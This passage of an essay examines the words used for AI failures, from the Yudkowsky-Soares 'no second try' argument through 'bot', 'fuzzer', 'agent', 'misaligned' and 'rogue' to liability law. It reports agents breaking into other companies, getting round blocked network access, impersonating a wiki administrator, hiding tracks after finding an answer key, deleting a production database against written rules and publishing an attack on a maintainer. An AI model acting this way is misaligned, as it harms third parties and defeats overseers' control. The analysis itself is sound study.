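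A repair for a rare failure is hard to check. If a model fails in 0.2 per cent of runs and the repair does nothing, there is still a 55 per cent chance that 300 reruns will all succeed.

### Failures that allow no second try

All these methods depend on having another chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that with sufficiently powerful AI there will not be one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

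1. People get complicated technology right by letting it fail, finding out why and trying again.
2. If an AI were powerful enough to defeat humanity and pursued an objective nobody wanted, its first serious failure would be fatal, and nobody would be left to try again.
3. Developers can test their methods only on systems that lack this power, and methods that work on those may not work on a system that has it.
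4. The methods would therefore have to work the first time, under conditions in which nobody had been able to test them.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that present methods would almost certainly fail such a trial. The history of ordinary software supports their starting point. The student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, for instance, passed an acceptance test with many faults still in them.

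The second premise combines a forecast about what AI will be able to do with a point about irreversibility, which is not unique to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to space probes, which engineers can rarely repair once something has gone badly wrong. NASA had no second try with the Mars Polar Lander, although the likely cause of its loss was only a missing requirement. A failure can have permanent consequences whether it comes from a reversed symbol, an unlucky draw or an unwanted objective.

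AI might differ in kind from space probes on the third premise. Probes also meet conditions that nobody reproduced on the ground, but a lander's program doesn't change its behavior because engineers are watching it or can no longer reach it, so more realistic tests make it safer. A system that pursues an objective could behave well for as long as it expected people to correct it, and act differently once they could not. Developers would then learn little from good results with weaker systems about how a more powerful one would act when they could no longer correct it. The premise does not rest entirely on such deception, because a more powerful system would also have options that earlier ones never had to turn down.

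Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the best-known reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), before the book appeared. He accepts that developers must get the critical attempt right the first time, but argues that they can learn from weaker systems beforehand. Those systems will fail in smaller ways, and researchers can study the failures, produce them deliberately in experiments and find out which remedies work.

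The events of 2026 give this reply some support. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits, and now it does so routinely. But the same events also show how a developer can miss or misread a failure. A break-in from January went unnoticed until at least August. Anthropic's first diagnosis of the others was too favorable to its models, and the written reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 led even an automated monitor to judge that no real harm was being done.

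Smaller failures also have to resemble the large one closely enough for the remedy to carry over. That is more likely if each generation of models differs only a little from the one before, and less likely if abilities jump or if training teaches models to conceal what earlier ones did openly. If Anthropic's reading of the Philadelphia tip is right, the tip is of little use for understanding this danger, since a rule about forms would probably have prevented the tip. The break-ins are more instructive because Claude Mythos 5 kept finding reasons to continue with a harmful task while people could still switch it off.

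## The names bot, fuzzer and agent

Anyone who calls an AI system a bot, a fuzzer or an agent also makes a rough prediction about how it will behave, often without meaning to. Suppose Railway's server had refused the command to delete PocketOS's storage volume. Someone told that a bot had sent the command would expect it to send the same one again or stop. If told it was a fuzzer, they would expect thousands of slightly different commands until one got through. If told it was an agent, they would expect it to read the refusal and look for another way to get rid of the credential mismatch.

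Railway's server accepted the first command, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused, but other cases give some idea. When OpenAI closed off its agents' routes to the internet in July, the agents soon found another. Nearly all the models in Gui's coding tests looked for other ways to get the leaked answers that Gui had removed. But one of Anthropic's research models stopped an attack as soon as it identified the target as real, although it carried on in most reruns. A good name should therefore lead people to expect the system to look for another route in many runs, but not all.

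### Bot

"Bot" is short for "robot". Many early internet bots ran on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a system of text chat rooms called channels. Robey Pointer wrote Eggdrop, the oldest IRC bot still maintained, in December 1993 to stop intruders from taking over a channel. Eggdrop looks like another participant to other users. It can stay connected all day and give operator powers to the people on its list, and it can resist a takeover because somebody wrote a script for that case. Most bots today do more routine work, such as fetching web pages for search engines, and together they generate more than half of all web traffic.

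In a botnet, "bot" means one of the hijacked computers. The person who controls them, the bot herder, often sends commands through an IRC channel, and the computers' owners may not know. If the victim of an attack blocks one kind of traffic, the herder can order another, so a botnet can seem very adaptable even though the herder is the one adapting. In 2006 Jeanson James Ancheta became the first person in the United States to go to prison for profiting from botnets.

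The word "bot" therefore suggests fixed instructions and an owner. Every language model agent does have an owner, since some person or company launches it, pays for it and can normally switch it off. The agent's harness is a fixed program, but the command it runs next depends on what the model writes, so the agent does not follow fixed instructions. Someone who hears that a bot deleted PocketOS's database will look for a bad line in a script or for a person who gave the order, but by Crane's account there was neither.

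The word "bot" acquired a legal meaning because of bots that pass for people on social networks. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an "automated online account" whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". The definition doesn't specify how the bot works, so it covers both an account that posts the same advertisement every hour and one that posts whatever a language model writes.

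*Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. The prohibition applies to the person or company using the bot, who is not liable if they disclose that it is a bot.

These provisions are so narrow that they would not have covered the false murder tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, even if the police had been in California. The model filled in an anonymous form and had no account, nobody was selling anything or seeking votes, and Anthropic did not mean to mislead anyone. *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have extended the definition of a bot to any automated application that a reasonable person could take for a human being. An earlier version of the bill provided that "a bot shall" disclose what it is. Legislators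 changed this to require the person who uses the bot to ensure that it does, so the duty falls on somebody who can pay the proposed penalty of $1,000 per violation. A committee held the bill in August 2025, and it went no further that session.

### Clanker

Some programmers want a word that sounds more mechanical than "agent". In *Clanker*, Ronacher (2026) argues for the title word, which the writer William Tenn used in 1958 for the robots in science fiction films. A 2005 *Star Wars* video game made it an insult for droids, and in 2025 it became a common insult for AI.

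Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, uses language models every day and finds them very useful, but he objects to calling them "agents". In ordinary speech, he argues, an agent decides things on someone's behalf and can take the blame. A language model in a loop cannot take the blame, but calling it an agent lets people shift the blame to it. "If it drops your database it was not at fault, you were," he writes, a month after the PocketOS deletion. When his coding tool proposes a change to somebody's software, he considers the proposal his own.

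Readers had objected that "clanker" sounds like a slur, and one compared it to the worst racist insult in American English. Ronacher replies that racism is something people do to other people. He argues that insulting a model, like swearing at a car, degrades nobody, and that comparing it to racism makes light of what real victims suffered. He does not accept that a program might have feelings just because it writes in the first person. Others asked whether he would regret the word if machines one day deserved moral consideration. He allows that they might, and says people should then change how they speak, but he does not think this would turn today's machines into people. He is even less persuaded by the idea that a future machine might take revenge for the insult.

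Some online jokes about clankers borrow the imagery of slavery and segregation, with the robot standing in for Black people. Ronacher calls this horrible and says he will drop the word "clanker" if that becomes its main use.

Ronacher's argument is mostly about responsibility, and it is strong on that subject. It oversimplifies the database case a little, because "you were" refers to only one party, and at PocketOS the design of Railway's API and Cursor's safeguards also mattered. Later in the essay, Ronacher extends the blame to the people who design, deploy and market these systems.

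"Clanker" works much less well as a description. It fits a thermostat as well as a chess program, though only the chess program changes its path to a goal. Someone who learns that a clanker deleted a database can't tell what it would have done if the server had rejected the command. If they take "just a tool" literally, they will probably expect less initiative than these systems show. The word may not even create the distance Ronacher wants. In *Star Wars* it is an insult for droids that talk, argue and take sides in a war, so it may make a system seem more like a character than like a compiler.

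### Fuzzer

A fuzzer is a program that tests other software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. The name comes from a project at the University of Wisconsin. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) says the project began one stormy night, when one of the researchers was working from home over a telephone line and the rain kept adding stray characters to what he typed. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed ordinary programs.

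The three then produced the noise on purpose. Their program, fuzz, generated streams of up to 100,000 random characters, and a second program passed these to software that normally takes input from a person at a keyboard. They tested 88 Unix utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on several versions of Unix. A utility failed if it crashed or ran without finishing. On the version that did best, 12 of 49 utilities failed (24.5 per cent), and on the worst, 25 of 75 did (33.3 per cent). One of the bugs came from the same programming practice that had let the Morris worm into computers the year before. When the Wisconsin group repeated the tests in 1995 on nine versions of Unix, the results were better, but "just not enough better", according to *Classic Fuzz Command Line*.

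Two features of the method matter for the name. First, the generator uses no information about the program it is testing, and Miller and colleagues compare it to a random walk through the program's possible states. Second, the result depends on a simple outside check, since anyone can see whether a program has crashed. The check was deliberately coarse, so a utility that finished normally passed even if it printed nonsense.

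Random input often fails to get far into a program. Suppose a program rejects any file that does not begin with a particular four-letter code. There are 26^4, or 456,976, possible codes, so a blind fuzzer that writes random letters will get past this check about once in half a million files, and the rest of the program will go almost untested.

Later fuzzers use code coverage, a record of which parts of the program each input causes to run. If the program checks the four-letter code one letter at a time, a file with the right first letter makes the program run a line that no earlier file had reached. The fuzzer keeps that file and varies it further. If it tried every letter in each place in turn, it would need at most 4 × 26, or 104, files. Real fuzzers search less systematically and need more files, but still far fewer than if they had to guess all four letters at once. American Fuzzy Lop,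 which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, made this approach popular.

A fuzzer can also target a chosen part of the program. If an engineer has just rewritten the code that handles dates, the fuzzer can measure how close each input comes to that code and spend most of its time on variations of the closest inputs. It largely skips inputs that reach new code but lead away from the target, which a fuzzer guided by coverage would favor.

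### A language model as a fuzzer

A language model could supply the inputs at any of these stages. It might write the four-letter code on the first attempt, because it had read the program's documentation or seen thousands of similar files in training. Other software would still run the program, watch for a crash and decide which inputs to keep.

In *Re*, a reply on the security mailing list Dailydave, Sean Heelan (2025) recommends using language models this way. He got the best results when he didn't treat the model as a mind to converse with. He prefers to generate a huge number of answers, expect most to be nonsense, and use an "oracle", an independent check, to pick out the good ones. He would be content if one answer in a million were correct.

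That works only if the oracle is extremely reliable. If it wrongly accepts one bad answer in a thousand, a million answers will yield about a thousand false successes along with the single real one. A crash is an excellent oracle because it is rarely a false alarm. There is no equally reliable way to check whether a proposed fix to the staging environment is sensible.

Heelan was replying to an argument about whether fuzzing is a form of reasoning. Dave Aitel, who started writing fuzzers when many experts thought the idea stupid, had said that fuzzing is reasoning and that language models also reason, in a different way. Thomas Dullien answered that the question hardly matters, because someone who lights a fire by striking two stones together doesn't have to show that the stones reason. Dullien regretted that he had dismissed fuzzing early on for involving so little hard thinking.

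Dullien is surely right that results are what count when the aim is to find crashes. But predicting what a system will do when something blocks it requires knowing how it gets those results, because a process without a goal won't look for another method when its first one fails.

"Fuzzer" is a fair name for a language model when someone asks it for many attempts and an outside check selects among them. The name also partly fits when many agents are working, as at OpenAI in July, because one success among many failures is then enough for a discovery. It fits less well when a system plans several steps ahead or changes its method. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records what has worked, so keeping notes is not enough to distinguish such a system from a fuzzer. But that fuzzer only varies the input to one program, and it has nothing left to try if someone disconnects the program. When OpenAI's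 agents got stuck, they went on to the scoring program and then to another company, where varying the original input would not have led them.

Calling an agent a fuzzer also makes its attempts sound harmless and easy to repeat. People normally run a fuzzer on a test copy, where a crash does no damage and the next attempt follows at once. PocketOS's agent made one attempt, on the real database, and nothing checked the command before it took effect.

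### Agent

The word *agent* comes from the Latin *agere*, to do, and chemists, economists and lawyers used it before computer scientists did. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces its use in AI to a 1973 paper. That paper described a kind of program called an actor as an agent that "plays a role on cue according to a script", a description that would also fit the IRC bot Eggdrop.

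Later definitions moved away from scripts. In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. In the weak sense, an agent is a system that works without people's direct intervention and with some control over its own actions, communicates with other agents or with people, responds to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. In the stronger sense, people also describe the system in terms normally used for humans, such as belief, intention and obligation.

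PocketOS's agent easily meets the weak definition. It worked without Crane's intervention, exchanged text with its user and responded to the credential mismatch. It also showed initiative by searching for a token that nobody had told it to use. Much of the argument is about whether it meets the stronger definition. Wooldridge and Jennings had warned that "agent" might become a "noise term" that people use to mean anything.

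Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to distinguish agents from other software. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and whose actions affect what it senses later. The last condition excludes a payroll program, because the cheques it prints do not normally change what it reads next. A language model in a harness meets the condition, because it reads the result of each command. So does a thermostat, which warms the room and then measures the new temperature. The definition includes many systems that respond to the effects of their actions but never change their method.

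"Its own agenda" is also awkward for a system that gets its task from a user. Simon Willison, a programmer, avoids the phrase in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025). He had disliked the word "agent" for years and had once collected 211 definitions of it on Twitter. In September 2025 he settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. The tools are whatever actions the harness can carry out. The goal can come from a user or another model, and it gives the loop a stopping point.

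This is close to how most people who build such systems now use the word, and it is easy to apply. But "to achieve a goal" only describes why somebody started the loop and when it should end. It leaves open whether the model selects each step because of what the step will achieve, which the formal tests of agency are meant to determine. A model that had learned one fixed routine for repairing staging environments would still be an agent in Willison's sense, and when the routine failed, the model might just run it again.

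Willison firmly rejects another common meaning of "agent", a replacement for human staff, because software cannot be held accountable. He adds that people can form goals of their own and AI agents cannot. The July incident makes that second claim harder to defend without qualification. OpenAI's agents adopted a goal that nobody had given them, finding out how Hugging Face's records might reveal the scoring, although they did so to complete a task that people had set.

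### Degrees of agency

If thermostats and coding agents both qualify, it may be better to ask how much of an agent something is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions and extract four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is how far the system can act without outside direction. At level 1 it can do a single task by itself, and at level 5 it needs no oversight at all.
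- Efficacy is how much it can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people.
- Goal complexity rises as the system handles longer plans, more subgoals and more conditions.
- Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

Calling AlphaGo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Waymo self-driving car all "agents" hides most of the differences between them. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, also gets 3 for autonomy when it can use tools, but it gets 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. The Waymo car gets 2 for generality and 4 for everything else.

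The scheme also explains how a system can become more dangerous without any change to the model. If PocketOS's token had covered only web domains, the agent would have had the same autonomy, goals and range of skills, but much less efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count a goal of the form "achieve X without letting Y happen" as more complex than X alone. PocketOS had a goal of this kind, since it wanted a working staging environment without losing any data.

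Efficacy is the dimension that fits coding agents worst. A system that can only observe scores 0. Otherwise, the score starts at 1 for a small effect in a simulation and rises by one for each step up in the size of the effect and for each step from a simulated environment to a "mediated" one to a physical one. In a mediated environment the system acts only through people, and in a physical one it handles tangible objects. The deletion of a database fits none of these environments, because the agent acted outside a simulation, without a person in between, and touched nothing tangible. Yet the effect was as hard to reverse as many physical ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly in the mediated category, while noting that it can act more directly through APIs, as the agents of 2026 ordinarily do.

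Brinnae Bent, a researcher at Duke University, also favours treating agency as a matter of degree, but wants a system to meet a minimum requirement before it is called an agent. She points to two papers at the same AI conference with "agent" in the title. One was about several language models that make medical decisions together, and the other was about systems that learn by trial and error to play hide and seek. Tests written for one kind may be useless for the other, and a legislator who borrows a definition may not know which kind it describes.

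Under Bent's proposal, an agent must make lasting, measurable changes to its environment, pursue goals through plans of several steps, and track the state of its surroundings from one interaction to the next. A basic chatbot fails this test, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give one a profile. A thermostat also fails because it makes no plans. But the requirement about goals may exclude too much. Bent wants goals that adapt to the environment instead of "fixed optimization targets". A strict reading would rule out a chess program, whose goal never changes, even though it is one of the clearest examples of a system that changes its path to reach a goal.

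Neither proposal has settled what "agent" means. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which builds on Bent's dimensions and collects tests for each, still finds that the term has no widely accepted definition. A year earlier, Willison had claimed agreement only among people who build software with language models, and he expected others to go on meaning different things by the term.

### Whether they are normal agents

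Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, make a different complaint. They argue that language model agents are not agents in the normal sense by any of the usual definitions, because it is often unclear what the agent is. To say that an agent has a plan, one has to be able to pick it out from its surroundings, follow it through time, recognise it when it runs again, and describe it without contradiction. A human being's body makes most of this easy. Perrier and Bennett name four properties of language models that make it difficult:

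- A model keeps no record between calls, so if the harness drops a line of the history, the agent may lose a commitment it had made.
- The output can vary when the request stays the same.
- A small change of wording can change the behaviour a great deal.
- Everything reaches the model as text, so it acts on a description of the world, which may be wrong or incomplete.

They support this mainly by argument, and later evidence is mixed. The sentence that made Vaid's agents much more likely to cheat shows sensitivity to wording, and PocketOS's agent may have acted on a bad description of the storage volume. But Thinking Machines got a model to repeat its output exactly, and leading models rarely contradicted themselves in Graham and colleagues' tests.

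Perrier and Bennett are most persuasive when they argue against picturing an agent as one lasting individual. In the July incident, many copies of two models picked up goals from one another, so the question of what "the agent" wanted has no clear answer. Something could still have been pursuing a goal, because the same aim can recur across runs without any individual lasting from one to the next, as when agents replaced the message board that OpenAI had erased.

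### Agents in law

In law, "agent" has a different meaning. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, take the definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law. An agency relationship exists when two people, the principal and the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent then owes the principal loyalty and care, and the agent's authorized actions bind the principal.

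Authority can cover acts that nobody mentioned. In one of their examples, an employer hands an assistant an urgent document at three in the afternoon and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a courier for $150, although the post would have cost $75. This is probably within the assistant's authority, because a reasonable person in that position could believe the employer would agree.

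The same test shows what was wrong at PocketOS. A human assistant assigned to repair the staging environment might reasonably have restarted a server without asking. But given written rules against destructive commands, the assistant could hardly have believed that the company consented to deleting a storage volume, even after finding a token that allowed it. Railway's server checked only whether the token was valid and had no way to check whether the company consented.

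Software cannot be an agent in law, since it cannot consent to anything. The usual penalties wouldn't deter it either. A human agent who goes too far may lose pay, have to honour the contract personally or face a lawsuit, but a language model has no money or career to protect. Desai and Riedl therefore use the law as a list of problems to solve by other means. They think APIs can restrict what an AI agent does, in some respects more strictly than the law restricts a person, and they want developers to train models in something like the duty of loyalty. The PocketOS case shows the risk of relying on APIs alone, because the API there made the deletion possible.

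The legal sense of "agent" partly answers Ronacher's fear that the word lets people shift the blame onto a machine, because in law, having an agent makes people responsible for more than their own acts. But the law also recognises the agent as a second party who can be at fault, and companies have tried to use this to avoid liability. After an Air Canada chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not offer, the company argued that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

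"Agent" in the technical sense is the most useful of these names for predicting what a language model in a harness will do next, as long as the reader does not also assume the legal sense.

| Name | Mechanism it implies | What it predicts after a blocked attempt | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | A script, or commands from a person in control | It repeats the step or stops, unless the script or the controller provides another | Nobody writes a language model's next step in advance |
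| Clanker | A machine of some kind | Nothing definite | It covers thermostats and chess programs alike, and recalls robots with personalities |
| Fuzzer | Many varied attempts, with an outside check to pick out the successes | It sends more variations of the same kind | A language model can switch to a different kind of action, and may do harm before any check |
| Agent, in computing | Steps towards a goal, chosen in the light of earlier results | It looks for another way to reach the goal | Some runs stop or repeat themselves, and there may be no single lasting individual with stable aims |
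| Agent, in law | A person who has agreed to act for a principal | The person reports back, or finds a way that the principal would accept | Software cannot consent, and penalties do not deter it |

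## The names misaligned, rogue and malfunctioning

People who call an AI system "misaligned", "rogue" or "malfunctioning" are diagnosing something that has already gone wrong, often before anyone has investigated. The names "bot" and "agent", by contrast, lead people to expect certain behaviour from a system.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small improvement to the code of Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing scientific plots. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, saw that the account belonged to an AI agent and rejected the proposal, because the project restricts the use of generative AI and keeps its easier tasks for people who are learning to contribute. The agent then published a blog post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy.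 It apologised in a later post.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work for long periods with little supervision. Its operator had described its character in a file of instructions. According to *Is crabby-rathbun a misaligned agent?*, an essay named after the agent's account, he called it a "scientific programming God" in the file and told it, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you. Push back when necessary." The operator later came forward, apologised and removed the post. He said he had only wanted to find out whether the agent could contribute to scientific software.

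The agent may have attacked Shambaugh because he was keeping its proposal from being accepted. But Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* points to an earlier post on the same blog that looks like an unfilled template, with blanks for the day's topic and its "key insight". If the agent wrote a post after every task, this one may have been a routine report on a task that went badly, written in the combative voice its operator had asked for. Neither account mentions a second run, which might have shown whether the agent was pursuing a goal or following a habit.

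### What counts as misaligned

In its widest sense, "misaligned" covers any gap between what a system does and what people intended. It applies to the attack on Shambaugh and the PocketOS deletion, but also to the clean-up script with the reversed comparison. It also applies to the case of Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta. She told an agent not to delete emails from her inbox, and it deleted them anyway. According to the essay on the matplotlib case, the instruction had dropped out when the record of the session was shortened to fit the model's limits, which is an ordinary fault in how the software handles its records. Because "misaligned" applies to all of these cases, an engineer learns little more from it than from "failure".

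It helps to say whose intention the system departed from, and in what form. The essay borrows a scheme from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes several things an AI system can be aligned with, including people's values, intentions and instructions. The attack on Shambaugh went against the operator's intentions and against common values, since it harmed someone for doing his job. The essay argues that it was still aligned with the instructions. This goes a little too far, because the instructions were compatible with the attack but did not require it. A polite defence of the code would also have been a way to "push back".

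The PocketOS case was nearly the reverse. The agent broke written rules against destructive commands, possibly while trying to do what the company wanted. The two cases therefore need different fixes. The matplotlib agent needed better instructions, such as the rule the essay suggests against publishing anything about an identifiable person without the operator's approval. PocketOS already had a suitable rule, but nothing enforced it.

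A second definition depends on what the AI wanted. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) describes a common way of sorting AI disasters into three groups. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators did not. In an accident, an error caused an outcome that the people in charge did not want.

By this definition the PocketOS deletion looks like an accident, since the agent wanted to fix a credential mismatch and nothing suggests that it wanted the company to lose its data. The attack on Shambaugh fits misalignment better, if the agent meant to damage his reputation. But a strict reading of "wanted" would also make the paperclip disaster an accident, because that AI wants paperclips and kills people only as a side effect. The definition has to include harm that a system accepts in pursuing its goal if it is to cover this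 standard example of misalignment. The PocketOS deletion could then also be misalignment, if the agent knew what it was deleting.

Grace doubts that disasters divide neatly into misalignment, misuse and accident. In her example, Bob buys an AI system that plans business strategy because it will save his company, although he suspects that within a few centuries such systems will control everything and use it to keep many twenty-first-century businesses nominally thriving. The outcome suggests misalignment because the AI's strange values win, but it also suggests misuse because Bob chose it knowingly. It may have been an accident for the legislators who left the choice to people like Bob. The attack on Shambaugh, though on a much smaller scale, also needed both an operator who wrote a belligerent character and a model that took it further than he wished.

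*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a third definition, under which a system is misaligned when it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Harm that it causes unknowingly is a mistake. This definition excludes the clean-up script, because the script has no knowledge of anything. But the definition may be too narrow, because it also seems to exclude the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. That agent is a textbook example of a system that learned the wrong goal, yet there is no sign that such a small network knew what its designers intended.

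For PocketOS, the answer depends on whether the relevant knowledge is what the deletion would affect or what the company wanted. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which would make the loss of the live data a mistake. But the text it had been given included the rule against destructive commands, so it may well have known that the company did not want it to send the command at all. The matplotlib agent had less reason to expect its operator to object, because the operator had told it to stand its ground.

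Finding out what a model knew is difficult. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos came across an answer key on a badly configured machine. A tool Anthropic was trying out, which translates a model's internal activity into words, showed the model working out how to cover its tracks. Alexander takes this as proof that a model can know it is breaking the rules and carry on. At PocketOS, Crane had only the agent's own account. Even Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of several break-ins because that explanation relied on what Claude said it believed.

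The most useful definition, which lies between the widest and the narrowest, treats misalignment as a gap between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intend. The script is not misaligned, because it pursues nothing, while the CoinRun agent is misaligned whether or not it knows it is. Investigators can test for such a gap by blocking a harmful step or removing its benefit, without first working out what the system thinks or knows. Under this definition, a system can also be misaligned without failing, as the CoinRun agent was throughout training, when it had the same wrong goal but collected every coin it was supposed to.

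### Rogue

"Rogue" is a stronger word than "misaligned" because it suggests that a system has rebelled or turned malicious. The Associated Press used it in July in the title of its report on the Hugging Face attack, *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026). Two months later the agency warned journalists against describing AI as if it had human characteristics.

Samuel Hammond, whose view Alexander reports, would reserve "rogue" for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By this standard, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were merely misbehaving. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) agrees on the facts but says that the agents had "gone rogue", because they broke into another company's network without any human's knowledge or approval. It adds that the models' weights never left OpenAI's computers, so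 someone could have unplugged the machines as a last resort.

Because the two meanings are so different, it is often clearer to say what the system did. Oliver Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) separates four kinds of event: breaking into someone else's computers, breaking out of the place where the system is supposed to run, escaping completely, and infiltrating an organisation as an insider. The first two have happened, and Sourbut considers the other two hypothetical but perhaps close. The matplotlib agent published an insulting article on its own blog, which is none of the four.

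Other critics would drop the word *rogue*. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli compares the agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without help, because the child had learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. Navaroli's larger objection is that human-sounding language hides both the flaws that people have designed into these systems and the people who are accountable for them. The Associated Press recommends that journalists explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

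That is good advice for a news report. The comparison with the child is less helpful to Navaroli's case, because she attributes the child's success to skill at recognising patterns and "a ton of motivation". The child wanted to play a game, and would probably have tried something else if the password had been different. It would be silly to call this "going rogue", but a parent who wanted to keep the child offline would have to consider the motivation.

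In *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) makes a more specific complaint. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents, when they struggled to collect data for routine research tasks, got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones. Higgins takes "rogue" to mean independently deciding to do something prohibited, and he saw no evidence that anyone had prohibited the access. He may be right about those cases, but in the Hugging Face attack the agents' instructions limited them to one specified weakness, and many of them wrote that the attack was out of scope. Higgins denies that AI can act independently, but he also says that agents without proper restrictions will attempt such tasks "using whatever means are available", which is close to a description of goal-directed behaviour.

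His main concern is that the word lets companies avoid responsibility. He objects to OpenAI's statement that "AI agents in our research environment" had sent data to outside services, because it makes the agents responsible. Others share the concern. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Fortune (2026) that phrases like "going rogue" make it harder to control AI. Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* says that talking about AI as though nobody had designed it is a rhetorical trick that hides the companies' role. *Controller Error*, an essay on press coverage, argues that the wording affects policy, because people who blame a rogue AI will ask for limits on what AI can do, while people who blame a negligent operator will ask for rules on liability.

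In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Nanna Inie recommend describing people as the ones who act, and admit that the results can be clunky. The results can also be false, which is a bigger danger. "OpenAI staff used AI to break into Hugging Face" makes people the actors, but no member of staff was trying to break in. "OpenAI ran a test in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face" is true and still names the company.

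A writer can also reject the word "rogue" without playing down the danger. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good clickbait. It also reports that OpenAI's agents posed as the administrator of a German-language wiki, using an account name in which a Cyrillic letter replaced an identical-looking Latin one.

### Whether a goal excuses the maker

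Saying that a system pursued an unwanted goal does not relieve its maker of liability. Employees have goals of their own, and their employers still pay for much of the harm they do at work. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, explain the American rule, under which an employer takes on the employee's entire share of the fault. In one Pennsylvania case, the jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer at 64 per cent, above the 60 per cent threshold at which it could have to pay all the damages.

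An AI system cannot be sued or pay damages, so the argument for holding the company behind it responsible is even stronger. Brinsa points out that someone chose the model, connected it to tools and issued its credentials, which makes autonomy itself "an engineered condition". A diagnosis of goal-directed failure may also count against the company. If its engineers know that a model looks for ways round obstacles, the company will find it hard to argue that the next case was unforeseeable.

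"Rogue" is riskier than "goal-directed" in this respect. An employer is generally liable only for what employees do as part of their work, and may escape liability when they act for their own purposes. A company that calls its agent rogue suggests the same excuse for itself. The facts will seldom support that excuse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still trying to pass OpenAI's test, and the PocketOS agent was still trying to repair the staging environment.

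### Experiments on wording and blame

Even when the law is clear, the way people talk about AI may still influence the public or a jury. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that phrases such as "the AI decided" subtly make the machine seem to be in control instead of people, but adds that controlled research is still needed. The few existing experiments support critics of the word "rogue" less than one might expect.

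In an early experiment, reported in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), participants gave an AI more responsibility for a picture when the text presented it as an artist than when the text presented it as a tool used by an artist. The two texts also had different stories, so the experiment did not test grammar alone.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tested two wordings of the same story. In it, a medical chatbot recommended a dangerous cure that put several people in hospital and killed one. Each of the 122 participants, all students, read about the case and rated each party's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 100. In one version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the company had designed the chatbot and the recommendation "was generated".

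The average ratings were almost identical. The chatbot averaged 49.9 when the text described it as an agent and 49.1 when described as an instrument, and the company averaged 72.1 and 69.3 respectively. Differences appeared only in a statistical model that also included the students' self-reported experience with AI. In that model, less experienced students held the chatbot more responsible when the text described it as an agent. The agent wording also reduced the company's responsibility in the model, although the company's plain average was slightly higher with that wording. Petersen and Almor conclude that experience protects people from the effect of wording, but the reduction in the company's responsibility was larger among more experienced students. The study is only weak evidence that wording can matter.

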